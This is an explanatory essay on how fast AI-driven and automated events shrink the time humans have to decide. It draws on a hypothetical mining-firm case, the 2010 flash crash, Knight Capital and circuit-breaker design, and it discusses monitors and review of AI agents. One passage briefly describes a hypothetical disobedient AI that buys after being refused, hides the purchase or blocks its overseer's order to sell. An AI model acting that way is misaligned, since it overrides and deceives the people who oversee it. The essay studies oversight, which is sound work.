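# How AI-driven events can shrink the time humans have to decide

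## Why an obedient AI does not guarantee time to think

Artificial intelligence can speed up trading, military operations and scientific research so much that the chance to make a decision passes before anyone has thought it through. Much AI safety research deals with systems that might ignore, deceive or resist the people in charge of them. Lack of time to decide is a separate problem that can arise even when every AI involved does exactly what its owner wants, because the deadline depends on competitors and events.

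Two invented mining firms, Aster and Birch, each run an AI that looks for mines to buy and always asks a director before it commits money. A bankrupt company offers a copper mine to the first buyer to meet its price. Both AIs find the offer within seconds and send their directors a recommendation with a geological survey attached. Aster's director says yes after a minute, without opening the survey. Birch's director wants to ask a geologist about flooding, and the geologist calls back forty minutes later. By then Aster owns the mine. Birch's AI waited for its director and would have carried out either answer, but Birch lost the mine because of the delay, so its director will probably say yes within a minute next time.

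### The decision window

An AI's *overseer* is the person or body it takes instructions from and defers to, here the director. A *corrigible* AI accepts correction, shutdown and changed instructions from its overseer. An *intent-aligned* AI tries to do what its overseer wants, even if the overseer is unwise, though it may get the facts wrong or misread those wishes. Birch's AI is both corrigible and intent-aligned. *Deliberation* means gathering facts, weighing options, consulting others and revising a view before choosing. Of the two directors, only Birch's was deliberating.

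The *decision window* is the time between the first sign that a choice is needed and the last moment when choosing still changes the outcome. Birch's window opened at nine and closed about a minute later, when Aster's offer went in. Nobody at Birch chose that closing time or knew it until afterwards. Corrigibility and intent alignment describe an AI's relationship to its overseer, so they don't determine the length of the window, which depends on what everyone else does.

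*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the same limit in its definition of control, which requires that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". The paper separates technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). A perfectly corrigible AI provides technical control but does not guarantee institutional control.

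### How thinking time shrinks

Not all of the window is available for thought. Someone has to notice the event, someone has to explain it to the overseer, and after the choice someone has to carry out the order. *Thinking time* is what remains:

thinking time = decision window − (detection + briefing + execution)

Suppose detection takes two minutes, briefing four and execution two. If these eight minutes are fixed, a 60-minute window leaves 52 minutes to think and a 10-minute window leaves two. The window shrinks to a sixth of its length, but the thinking time shrinks to 1/26. Further cuts also matter more when the window is already short. Cutting a 60-minute window by a tenth removes about 12% of the thinking time, while cutting a 10-minute window by a tenth removes half. An eight-minute window leaves no time to think, and with anything shorter, even an overseer who decides instantly is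 too late.

Nuclear engineers use a similar sum. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method called IDHEAS for estimating how likely a reactor crew is to fail at a task during an accident. Analysts add up the time the crew needs to diagnose the problem, decide what to do and carry out the action, including travel to the equipment. If the total exceeds the time available, they set the probability of failure to 1, however skilled the crew. An analysis that the NRC published for one reactor design located the end of this window by looking for the latest time at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria.

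Analysts rarely know either figure exactly, so a later version of the NRC method treats both as ranges and calculates the chance that time runs out. If P<sub>t</sub> is that chance and P<sub>c</sub> is the chance that the crew errs for other reasons, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>). With a 10% chance of ordinary error and a 30% chance of running out of time, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Both versions also count the feeling of time pressure separately, since it can cause mistakes even when the crew has enough time.

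The comparison with a reactor is limited because, in an AI-driven event, a business rival or an enemy can deliberately shorten the time humans have to decide. Physics determines how long a reactor's operators have, and engineers can estimate that time in advance from models of heat and flow.

The overheads do not have to stay fixed either. Software can detect an event in seconds and draft a briefing almost as fast, but the human part is harder to speed up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the timings of one incident with an AI agent at OpenAI. A monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after the review began. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had started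 to look, so faster alarms would have saved at most 18 minutes. This is a single case, and the timings do not separate deliberation from the work of shutting the run down.

### When decisions arrive faster than people can review them

Time can also run out while every individual window stays as long as it ever was. The overseer falls behind when

decisions per hour × minutes per review > number of reviewers × 60

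Suppose a company's AI agents send 30 requests for approval an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. That makes 150 minutes of work an hour, but two reviewers can do only 120. The backlog grows by 30 minutes of work every hour, so after four hours it reaches 120 minutes, and a new request waits a full hour before either reviewer opens it. If each request has a 60-minute window, every request from then on expires unread, even though nobody has shortened a deadline. The reviewers can keep up by spending four minutes on each request instead of five, or two minutes if the agents double their output. In practice, this is usually how a queue reduces deliberation, with reviewers still approving requests but giving each one less thought.

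Real volumes are far more than two people could read. At the AI company Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, after automated filtering and AI summaries. Spending five minutes on every flag would take more than 200 full-time staff. Because the 50 are selected, the other flags are not all urgent decisions that somebody missed, and a good filter could make the arrangement sensible. It would be much less sensible in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people needed to review, clearing them at that rate would take about 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably speed up. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it would be enough.

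The effects on people who try to keep up are fairly well studied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can scrutinise. Reviewers come to trust the automated output too much, repeated requests wear them down, and they begin approving by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning. Good oversight needs slow reasoning, but early evidence suggests that people supervising coding agents mostly use fast judgement.

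Hiring more reviewers would help, but companies that automate research may employ fewer human researchers who could do the checking. They may also spend the hours they save on making the AI more capable, which creates more to check. Both changes could widen what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a situation demands and the oversight people achieve.

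### What a deferential AI can do when its overseer is too slow

At Birch, the offer is open, the director is on the phone to the geologist, and the AI has no answer. It has three options that respect its overseer.

The AI can wait, which leaves the whole decision to the director. If the window closes first, the *default outcome* follows, meaning whatever happens when the human has not decided. For Birch, that means no mine. AI agents already spend much of their time waiting for people. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers worked with coding agents, and found that the pauses while people read, thought and typed often lasted so long that the servers had discarded their stored copy of the conversation. Sessions with Anthropic's Claude models are idle about 80% of the time while they wait for human input, according to a company figure that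 Pistillo and colleagues quote. Human review also takes up a larger share of a job as AI speeds up the rest. If a ten-hour job includes two hours of human review, and AI cuts the other eight hours to 48 minutes, review goes from a fifth of the job to about 70% of it. Review is then the obvious thing to cut, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into doing so.

An obedient AI can act under an *advance authorisation*, a human decision that lets a system act within set limits without asking again. In January the director might have told the AI to buy any copper mine below a certain price whose survey shows no risk of flooding. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design for software built around AI agents, recommends something like this for routine work. The agent proceeds alone inside a declared "envelope", and people review what falls outside it. The director did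 deliberate in January, on the facts available then, but the authorisation gave nobody time to think about this particular mine. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that an agent may still be following an order long after the person who issued it has turned to other work.

The AI can also act first and report afterwards. In this case, the director has given it a general instruction to use its judgement when no answer comes in time, and to give a full account straight afterwards. The AI buys the mine on its best guess of what she would want, tells her at once, and will sell it again if she says so. She still has the final say, but she starts thinking only after the purchase, and she is now deciding whether to undo it, which may be expensive or impossible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail where agents have already taken irreversible actions.

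An intent-aligned AI could be more resourceful than this. It could warn the director weeks ahead that such offers tend to vanish quickly, or ask the seller to hold the mine for an hour. The hold would give the director more time, but only if the seller agreed to it.

A disobedient AI would buy the mine after the director had refused, hide the purchase, or block her order to sell. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, targets such behaviour. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must never expand their scope without authorisation. Birch's AI meets both requirements, provided that it acts and reports only where its overseer has allowed it to. A rough way to tell disobedience from a shortage of time is to imagine that the director had a week to decide. An obedient AI would then have carried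 out her decision, while a disobedient one could still have defeated her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes autonomous misalignment, in which an AI pursues objectives that conflict with people's interests, from competitive deployment, and notes that the two need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards. Disobedience and a shortage of time can occur together, and an overseer with no time to think is badly placed to notice disobedience.

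### Five possible remedies

If an AI's obedience cannot give people enough time to decide, something else has to provide that time or make it unnecessary. There are five candidates, each addressing a different part of the problem.

1. Slow the events. A *slowing mechanism* is a rule or device that delays events so that people can decide, such as a halt in trading. It lengthens the window for everyone, and it generally needs either the rivals' consent or an authority over all of them.
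2. Decide in advance. People deliberate before the window opens and leave an authorisation behind. One side can do this alone, at the risk of having prepared for the wrong event.
3. Keep outcomes reversible. The window closes only when choosing no longer changes the outcome, so a contract that lets the buyer withdraw for thirty days turns a one-minute window into a thirty-day one.
4. Speed up deliberation. AI can cut the time for detection and briefing, and may help people weigh their options faster. The open question is how much of the thinking people can hurry, or hand over, while the decision is still theirs.
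5. Delegate the competition. AI systems hold their owners' position against rivals while the owners take as long as they like to work out what they want, an idea proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

The remedies also help with the review queue. Slower events and advance authorisations reduce the number of requests per hour, and faster briefings reduce the minutes spent on each request. The remedies apply at very different scales, from a market crash that lasts minutes to the possibility of AI research producing a century of change in a decade, where the slow overseer is a legislature.

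### Whether a safe default is enough

For much of what AI agents do, a slow overseer needs no extra time as long as the agent treats silence as a refusal. Under this rule, Birch misses out on the mine but keeps its money, and its director can go on consulting geologists. A coding agent that stops overnight because nobody has approved its next step delays its owner's work by only one night.

In a market, unlike in a reactor, a rival may determine how much is lost by following the default. If no one else wants the mine, Birch loses nothing when its director doesn't respond, because the director can buy it tomorrow. If Aster is also in the market, Birch loses the mine. And if Aster learns about the rule, it can time its bids for the hours when Birch's director is asleep.

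Suppose a mine bought after proper thought earns $10 million on average, and a mine bought on sight earns $7 million, because some of them flood. If both directors think first, each has an even chance of getting the mine and expects $5 million. If only one thinks first, the other expects $7 million and the careful one gets nothing. If both approve on sight, each expects $3.5 million. Each director does better by approving on sight, whatever the other does, so both expect $3.5 million when they could have expected $5 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues see the leading AI companies in a similar position, where each can slow its own work but "none can slow the others".

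The figures change if the default binds both sides. If the seller considered no offers until the following morning, both directors could call their geologists without losing anything by it. Aster and Birch could also agree to wait, if each could check that the other was keeping its word. Rivals have done this under far more hostile conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 arrangement that opened American and Soviet missile sites to inspectors from the other side.

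## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the Knight Capital failure

In what became known as the *flash crash*, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by more than 5% in five minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. About twenty minutes later, most share prices were back near their earlier levels. Trading programs did much of the selling. In the market where the crash began, prices started to recover just after an automatic halt stopped all trading for five seconds. Two years later, a software fault cost the broker Knight Capital over $460 million, although its staff had far longer to react.

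### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published the official account in a joint report in September 2010. A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the two sides settle it in cash rather than shares. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Investors use the E-mini to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall.

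Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that markets were already nervous on 6 May about Greece's finances, the British election and a coming report on US jobs. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume the market had traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' description reproduced in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

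On a calm day this rule keeps a large seller to a small share of the market. But volume counts trades, and it can be high even when few people want to own the contracts. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. These firms soon began passing contracts quickly among themselves. Suppose they pass the same 1,000 contracts from firm to firm ten times in a minute. That adds 10,000 to the volume, so the selling program's target for the next minute rises by 900 contracts, although no one has bought the contracts to keep.

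*Arbitrageurs*, who profit from gaps between the prices of similar assets, spread the fall to the stock market. They bought the now cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares, or sold SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. At 2:42 the Dow was down about 3.9% for the day. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone would have used those up in about 24 seconds. The fund's staff had, in principle, thirteen minutes to switch it off, but they would first have had to realise that an order placed for an ordinary reason was draining the market of buy orders.

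At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where all E-mini trading takes place, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The software is designed to break up chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software halts trading when a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the halt, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets a single price for the restart.

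Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. The timing suggests that the halt helped, though one crash cannot show what would have happened without it.

The exchange had authorised the halt in advance by choosing its trigger and length, so nobody there decided that afternoon to stop the market. Five seconds is far too short for deliberation, but it gave the market time to find buyers, because programs and a few quick humans could submit new orders for the auction to match.

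### Why shares kept falling, and how exchanges cancelled the trades

The halt applied only to the E-mini in Chicago and did not stop trading on other markets. US shares trade on many competing exchanges. Kirilenko and colleagues note that even for shares listed on NASDAQ, the NASDAQ exchanges handled only about a third of the trading later that year.

While the futures price was recovering, orders to sell individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) were still arriving and finding few buyers. Many were stop orders from small investors, triggered by the earlier fall. These investors had made their decisions in advance, perhaps months before, and probably hadn't imagined a market with almost no buyers. When ordinary offers to buy run out, the best one left may be a *stub quote*, a placeholder price such as one cent a share that a dealer posts without expecting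 anyone to accept it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

As the markets closed, officials from the stock exchanges agreed on a common rule for undoing the worst of these trades. The SEC chair said five days later that they would cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. By an early count, this affected 286 securities. Several options exchanges also cancelled some of their own trades on 7 May.

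If a share last traded at $40 before 2:40, a sale at $16 was cancelled, but an investor who sold at $17 had to bear the loss. Cancellation could also hurt people who had helped to steady the market. Someone who bought that share at $10 and resold it at $35 would have the purchase cancelled but not the resale, and would then have to buy the share again at around $40 to deliver it. Even so, because trades could be reversed, the exchanges had time after the close to settle what nobody could have settled trade by trade during those twenty minutes.

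### How much of the blame belongs to fast traders

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the crash on "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading", according to slides presenting the Kirilenko study, also titled *The Flash Crash*.

Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that traded through the day without building up large holdings, and labelled the most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They used only the three days before the crash to assign the labels, so that behaviour during the crash could not influence them. They then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price.

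During the crash, the relationship changed from the previous days for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. Across all four days, the two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund's program had 75,000 to sell. The High Frequency Traders apparently traded as they always did, taking on a few contracts and then getting rid of them, and no rule in the E-mini market required them to do more.

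In normal trading, when High Frequency Traders were net buyers in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for the following twenty. This fits the theory that fast firms profit by accepting offers that slower traders have not had time to update.

The study mostly refines the official account. In both, traders had little capacity to absorb a very large sale, but the study makes it hard to argue that high-frequency traders caused the crash by behaving abnormally. It is not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators based part of that account on an early version of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

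Other researchers disagree about the mutual fund's role. The market data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never placed orders for immediate execution. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the program's trades and found that about half its orders waited for buyers and half did not. They also argue that the usual trading link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. Another group found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The program was therefore probably not the whole cause, but none of these findings involves a program that disobeyed its owner.

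### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, more than four years after the joint report, police in London arrested a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao. The charge was *spoofing*, which means placing orders to move the price rather than to trade. Other traders and their programs treat a large sell order as a sign that the price is about to fall. According to The National, Sarao spent five years working from his parents' home in west London, using software he had designed to place enormous sell orders and quickly cancel them.

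He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail plus a year of home confinement, according to his law firm, Dechert (2020). Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats.

The case adds a possible cause that is missing from the 2010 account, but the size of its effect is unknown. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports only that his trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off. His guilty plea establishes that he deceived the market, but not how many of the Dow's lost points he caused, and the mutual fund's sale and the shortage of buyers remain part of any explanation. His method shows how someone can exploit programs without breaking into them, since a false order may be enough to mislead a program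 built to react to other people's orders.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes and 97 emails

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later its engineers moved the part of the code that counted completed trades, and nobody tested how this affected Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would now keep sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

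In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had 89 minutes to fix the fault before it did any damage, but did not detect it in that time.

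When the market opened, the old code began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion. In 37 companies, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. Spread over the 45 minutes, the eventual loss was about $10 million a minute.

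Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limit. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

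Knight's staff had forty-five minutes to act, over three times as long as the mutual fund's program took to trigger the E-mini halt, and nobody outside the firm was shortening that time. They spent it diagnosing the problem when they could have disconnected the system first. They may have been reluctant to cut off a broker with so many customers, and the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do so. Knight's system kept trading unless someone intervened, whereas the Chicago exchange halted trading automatically.

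Knight could have changed its default without anyone else's consent, unlike a firm that wants its rivals to slow down. It already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. Ten months before the failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when staff left test data running after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem but did not review its controls more broadly. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, the agency's first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

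### Price spikes that end before anyone can notice them

Some market events are too fast to leave any thinking time, however alert the staff. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), a preprint of a study published in a journal in 2013, reports 18,520 very brief crashes and spikes in share prices from 2006 to 2011, or about a dozen per trading day. To count as a crash, a price had to tick down at least ten times without ticking up and fall by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. One event lasted 25 milliseconds, whereas a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

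Johnson and colleagues argue that only machines take part in the market at timescales below about a second. The sizes of crashes and spikes lasting longer than a second followed a power law, as ordinary price movements often do, but the sizes of shorter ones did not. The change was complete at durations of about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes, near the limits of human reaction time.

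They explain this with a simple model. Each of N traders chooses one of 2<sup>m+1</sup> strategies, which respond to the last m price movements. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 160 traders would average ten to a strategy, and groups would buy or sell together by accident. With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and most of the 160 traders would have one to themselves. Price swings grow in proportion to N when traders crowd into a few strategies, but only roughly with √N when strategies are plentiful. A hundred times as many traders would make the swings 100 times larger in the crowded market and about ten times larger in the other.

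The data did not identify who made each trade, so the all-machine market is an inference from timing and from a model that leaves out a great deal. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may fit. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, offer one. They applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The rise looks less dramatic once one knows that 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, during a frenzy of buying in January. (The totals are not comparable with the 18,520, which came from a different set of shares.)

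The largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best buy and sell offers usually widened beforehand. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a momentary lack of offers, typically after traders cancel their orders, and that both humans and machines can cause this. In 60% of such events in 2007 and 2008, the trigger was a single large order, according to earlier research they cite.

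This is a serious challenge to the idea of a separate machine market, but it makes little difference to the people watching. Even if a person's order starts a 25-millisecond crash, the crash is over before that person can see it. The price also does not reliably correct itself. Henrichs and colleagues found that in most cases it was still near its new extreme when the event ended, and often it had not fully recovered after 50 to 100 more trades. However, a move of around 1% in one company's shares is seldom a disaster, and so far the number of these events is better evidence of how little humans can supervise at this speed than of great harm.

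### Where the comparison with other fields breaks down

The programs in both cases were corrigible in the sense that they did not resist their owners. The mutual fund's program sold at the rate the fund had set, and Knight could have disconnected its software at any time.

These trading programs were not intent-aligned in any strong sense, though, because they followed fixed rules and had no grasp of what their owners wanted. An AI that tried to do what Knight wanted would presumably have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In the flash crash, a selling agent with some judgement might have called the fund when buyers began to disappear. So Knight in particular is poor evidence that an intent-aligned AI would fail in the same way.

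The high-frequency traders' role is harder to dismiss, because their programs kept holdings small, as their owners wanted. There would have been little reason for even a much more capable program working for the same owners to keep buying from a seller with $4.1 billion to sell. The market might still have run out of buyers that afternoon if every firm had used an AI that did exactly what the firm wanted.

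Mistakes in markets are also unusually easy to contain or undo. Trades are entries in a ledger, so an exchange can cancel some of them afterwards. It can also halt all its trading at once, and regulators have since written rules to coordinate halts across exchanges. Low prices attract buyers, which helps slow a crash. But Knight's loss shows that these protections are incomplete even in finance, since the firm still had to pay for its unwanted positions.

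Other fields share only some of these features. Authorities can close a failing bank or lend to it. The victim of a cyber attack can restore deleted files from a backup, but cannot recall stolen files or order the attacker to pause. A *flash war*, a hypothetical conflict that escalates at machine speed, would lack both of the main safeguards that limited the flash crash, because no authority like an exchange could pause both armies and nobody could cancel a strike that had killed people. In AI research, a government can halt work by companies under its control but not by those abroad, and nobody can withdraw a discovery once rivals have learned it.

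## Trading halts, speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges can slow trading in three main ways. A *trading halt* stops it for minutes or hours after a large price move. A *speed bump* delays each order by a fraction of a second. A *batch auction* gathers orders over a short interval and fills them together at a single price. Only a halt lasts long enough for a person to think. Speed bumps and batch auctions make it less profitable to be slightly faster than other traders.

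### How US trading halts work

The five-second pause in Chicago in 2010 covered only futures. The stock exchanges had their own rule for halting trading, but share prices did not fall far enough that day to trigger it.

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, or *circuit breakers*, in 1988, a year after the Dow lost 22.6% in one day. They have had trouble ever since deciding how large a fall should trigger a halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from large financial firms, gives the history. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices kept falling when the market reopened, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed it for the day. The exchanges concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together, and raised the first one to 10%. That was too high to halt trading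 during the flash crash, when the Dow fell about 9% and then recovered.

The SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the current rules, which date from 2012. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A computer compares the index with the triggers every second, so nobody has to decide whether to stop trading.

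Individual shares are covered by a separate set of rules, the exchanges' limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan. Shares in most large companies can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can buy or sell it below $38 or above $42. When the lowest offer to sell drops to $38, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw the offers at that price. If any remain, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes, and can add another five. The band is 10% for smaller companies and wider for very low-priced shares. For large companies, it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

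Because the band follows the average, it stops sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that lost 3% every five minutes would stay inside its band but be down about 30% after an hour.

### Over a thousand pauses on 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, a sell-off in Asia spread to the US. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in individual shares and funds that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

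The New York Stock Exchange's own protections against a crash seem to have set off another safeguard, the pauses in fund trading. The price of a fund should follow the value of the shares it owns, but the exchange's protections kept nearly half of those shares from starting to trade there on time. Without those prices, traders had trouble judging what the funds were worth, and fund prices dropped steeply enough to trigger the pauses. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, since the price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although every Nasdaq share opened on schedule. Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a rush of trading combined with a shortage of people offering to trade, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*.

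Some pauses began within a minute of trading opening or resuming, according to the fund industry body ICI. When trading in a fund paused again that quickly, the first pause had ended before the fund's price stabilized.

### China's four-day circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of 2016 and suspended it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first day of the new rules, prices fell 7% and the market closed early. On Thursday it closed after 14 minutes of trading, according to Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China’s stock market today*. DW reported that only one of those minutes came after the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, according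 to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

Analysts quoted by DW thought investors had sold because they feared being unable to sell later. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. As prices approach the level that triggers a halt, people hurry to sell before it, which pushes prices closer to that level.

Suppose an investor needs cash by the evening and would lose the equivalent of 3% of her shares' value if she could not sell them today. If she sees a 10% chance that the market will close early, waiting costs her 0.3% on average, and she may well hold out for a better price. If she sees a 60% chance, waiting costs her 1.8% on average, so she would accept a price up to 1.8% lower to sell at once. In China, when trading resumed after the first pause, the index had only two percentage points left to fall before the market would close early. If enough investors sold at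 discounts like hers, their sales would trigger the closure.

A halt gives investors more time once it begins, but if they can see it coming, they may trade sooner than they otherwise would to get ahead of it. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory how this could make prices more volatile.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. Investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, whatever news arrives, so shares are riskier to own when a halt is likely. Some investors sell beforehand, and the price must fall until others are willing to take on that risk. The pressure to sell grows as the price approaches the level that triggers a halt. The model predicts bigger price swings, more trading and a greater likelihood of sharp falls in the market with the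 circuit breaker.

Chen and colleagues then tested the model on trading from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the S&P 500 future at the centre of the flash crash. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached its next trigger. A magnet effect would produce this pattern, but it is hard to be sure of the cause because a market that has just lost 5% tends to be volatile whether or not a halt lies ahead.

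Evidence from Chinese index futures is more mixed. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that neither volatility nor the chance of a fall changed when a halt was imminent, but sudden price jumps became more likely.

If the magnet effect is real, the Chinese design was unusually exposed to it. Prices in China swing more than in the US, so ordinary bad news could reach a 5% trigger, and Chen recommends wider limits for such markets. The two triggers were also close together, a design American exchanges had already regretted in 1997. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* instead proposes triggering halts by volatility rather than by the price level. In its model this weakens the magnet effect, presumably because there is no longer a fixed price at which sellers know trading will stop.

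### The four US halts of March 2020

After 1997 the American market-wide halt went unused for more than 22 years. Then, as the pandemic spread, falls in the S&P 500 triggered it four times in ten days. The index fell 7%, enough to trigger the halt, within six minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, within about a second of the opening on 16 March, and just before 1 p.m. on 18 March. Trading also paused at least once that month in over 28% of the shares listed on the two main US exchanges, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

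The halt system worked. Exchange staff opened a conference call each time a halt looked likely, and when the index had fallen 7%, more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had no automatic link to the signal, so its staff waited to hear the announcement on the call and then halted trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in those minutes. It took that long to pass on the message and carry it out even though the staff were expecting the news and the rule left them nothing to decide.

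It is less clear whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group conclude that they calmed the market without doing harm, because price swings died down after trading resumed and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. But three of the halts came just after the opening, when prices often swing before settling, and we can't know what would have happened on those mornings without a halt. The group was also made up of the exchanges that wrote the rules and advisers from firms that trade under them. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the trigger. That could suggest, as Vereckey reports, that it "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

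The same episode is the best evidence against a strong magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. On 16 March it fell as much as 12.18%, less than a percentage point short of the second trigger. WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. In April 2025, new US tariffs also sent the S&P 500 down about 6% in one day without triggering a halt. A handful of days cannot rule out a weaker effect, and on 16 March trading halted only a second after the market opened, which left no time for a rush to sell beforehand.

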